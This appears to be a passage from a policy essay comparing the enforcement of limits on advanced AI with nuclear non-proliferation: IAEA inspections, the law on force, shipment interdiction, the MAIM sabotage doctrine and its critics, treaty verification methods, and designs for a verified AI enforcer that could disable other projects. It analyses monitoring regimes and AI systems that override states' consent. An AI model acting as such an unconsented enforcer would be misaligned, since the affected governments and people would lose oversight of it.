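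Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and attacks have followed IAEA findings twice. The agency did not ask for either attack, and Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But a government that expects its declarations to become a list of targets will declare less. An AI agreement would have the same problem if the inspectors' reports went to a coalition that could switch off data centres.

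### The law on force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. It allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and lets the Security Council authorize force against a threat to peace. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, citing the American statesman Daniel Webster's 1841 test that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The Bush administration argued in 2002 that states should be able to act earlier against weapons of mass destruction, but most governments did not accept this.

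After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. The reaction to the raid on Syria was mild, but that did not change the law or mean that Syria had agreed to the raid.

Cyber operations are harder to classify. The Tallinn Manual, which legal experts published in 2013, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical attack. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but not on whether it was an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to defend itself. An intruder who only erased a laboratory's trained model would break no machines, so the experts might well have disagreed about that case too. Britain has said it sees no separate rule against violating a state's sovereignty in cyberspace, but France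 disagrees.

A company that trains a dangerous model has not attacked anyone. On the ordinary reading of international law, a coalition could lawfully disable its data centre by force only if the company's own government agreed, if an attack was under way or imminent, or if the Security Council authorized it. The United States and China can each veto Council resolutions, so the Council could not authorize force against either without its consent.

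### Stopping shipments

Some governments have looked for a method between inspection by agreement and air raids. In December 2002 Spanish sailors stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and the United States let it continue because it had no legal ground to keep the cargo. The next year President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. More than 100 governments have endorsed its principles, promising to search suspicious ships in their own waters or under their own flags. The United States also has boarding agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, where many ships are registered.

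The initiative gives its members no new right over a ship on the high seas without the consent of the country where it is registered. The AI equivalent would be a group of governments searching for smuggled chips in their own ports. A country that could not get chips might fairly complain that it had no say in the rule, but nobody would have crossed its border or broken anything it owned. The initiative works best when goods have to pass through another country's territory, which is true of advanced chips for most countries and much less true of software.

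### How far AI is like uranium

If somebody takes 25 kg of uranium from a store, the accounts no longer balance, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there learns nothing about copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The chips that train such models are easier to count, since few factories make them and they need a lot of electricity. Inspectors would therefore have much better evidence about the training of new models than about the use of existing ones.

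The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1970, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to keep tightening its limits, and might have to renegotiate each time. A raid can delay a nuclear programme by a few years, but might delay a rival's AI laboratory by only a few months if the laboratory kept a copy of its model and could rent other machines. Those few months could still matter a great deal if the rival was about to finish.

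Civilian uses made the NPT easier to accept. A power station usually runs on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb normally needs about 90, so members could have reactors without bombs. Nobody has found a comparable line for AI, since a model that finds flaws in software for its owner can also find them for an attacker. Strict limits on AI would therefore require members to give up more than the NPT did. Attacks on data centres would also do more harm, because hospitals and banks rent computing power in the same buildings as AI laboratories.

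Private companies also own most of the leading AI projects, whereas governments run or closely control nearly all uranium enrichment. A government that signed an AI treaty would first need power over its own companies, and the US government still relies on voluntary controls. An attacker might find that the data centre it hit belonged to a company from an allied country.

A nuclear bomb is dangerous mainly if someone decides to use it, and fear of retaliation has helped stop governments from doing so since 1945. Yudkowsky fears an AI that kills everyone because its makers have lost control of it, and retaliation cannot deter an accident. If his estimate of the danger is right, the case for stopping a project early is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. But the coalition that invaded Iraq was also confident about a danger that turned out not to exist, and it had far better means of checking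 than anyone now has for predicting what an AI will do before it is trained.

### Mutual sabotage as a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI head Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

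The three believe the AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. To make it more stable, they propose that states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and use AI to help with inspections. States would leave ordinary AI services alone.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, and both could usually tell when no attack had come. Under MAIM a state has to strike first, against a project that may be harmless, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND pointed out in 2025. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that states would know when a rival had crossed the line or could rely on sabotage to stop that rival. Abecassis, of MIRI, wanted earlier and more visible red lines, because an AI that is already improving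 itself may leave too little time to act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large training run in a hundred is a bid for dominance. A rival's spies correctly flag 90 per cent of those bids, but also flag 5 per cent of the harmless runs. Only about 15 per cent of their alarms would be real, and a state that acted on every alarm would mostly be sabotaging ordinary companies.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that states have often deterred one another with imprecise red lines. That is true, and the attacks on Iran show that some states will carry out this kind of threat. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and in Fuhrmann's survey the only actual attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed country came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona site and missed by a wide margin. The record gives no direct evidence about what would happen if the United States and China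 began to sabotage each other.

MAIM involves no consent, since each state would enforce a line that the other had not accepted. A verified system that could stabilize the world would also look like the kind of project MAIM is meant to stop. China would have strong reason to sabotage an American one before it was finished, however good the eventual proof. Dalrymple's coalition could reduce that danger by letting rivals check the specification early or admitting them as members.

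### Inspecting AI by agreement

Several groups have studied how inspectors might check an AI treaty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. They add that every method still needs research, and that the scheme needs its own safeguards against abuse of power. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford concluded that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology.

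MIRI's draft treaty depends on the same idea. The research it would restrict includes work that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as better ways of training a powerful model on scattered machines. The NPT has no such rule, and one would be hard to enforce because ideas leave no physical material for inspectors to measure. The independent evaluators that Amodei proposed are the closest equivalent to resident inspectors, but so far companies admit them voluntarily.

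Verified AI could help most by reducing what inspections reveal. IAEA inspectors have to enter a site to learn anything certain about it, and so they learn its secrets. A rival could learn what it needs to know, and little else, from a proof that a data centre had run only permitted programs. If an agreement also firmly banned using inspection data to choose targets, a government in Iran's position would have less reason to shut the inspectors out.

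### Where a verified enforcer belongs

The same verified AI system could fall on either side of the nuclear comparison, depending on who it governs and how it came to govern them.

| Design | Nearest nuclear case | Consent of those it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A country runs a gatekeeper on its own power grid | Safety rules for a country's own reactors | A domestic matter |
| Members put their own AI projects under a shared verified monitor and may leave | NPT safeguards | Yes |
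| Members sell chips only to buyers who accept the monitor | Export controls; the Proliferation Security Initiative | Partial, since a buyer may have no other supplier |
| The Security Council orders a state to accept the monitor | Iraq's disarmament after 1991 | Only through the state's UN membership |
| A coalition's system disables projects in countries that refused | Iraq in 2003; Iran in 2026 | No |
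| One laboratory or state disables everyone else's projects | Osirak; Stuxnet, if the usual attribution is right | No |

Dalrymple's 2024 gatekeeper falls in the first row when it runs a grid, and would fall in the second if governments agreed to require it before releasing powerful AI. His 2022 draft could fall in the second row or the fifth. It might move between them, with no new signature, on the date the system's duty changed from doing no harm to preventing harm by others.

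A treaty could avoid this by asking members to consent in advance to the system disabling any dangerous project on their territory. NPT members never agreed to anything so strong, since a breach only leads to a report to the Security Council. The treaty would also have to say whether members can leave. If a member can leave on three months' notice, the system must withdraw from its territory when the notice runs out, which may be just when its government has decided to build something dangerous. If a member cannot leave, a government can bind its successors permanently, which no NPT member has done.

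After North Korea left, several governments proposed that any state leaving the NPT should give back the nuclear equipment it had acquired as a member. Time-limited chips could have the same effect automatically. A member could leave whenever it liked, but it would have to start again with its own chips. If it managed to make them, the coalition would have to treat it like a country that had never signed.
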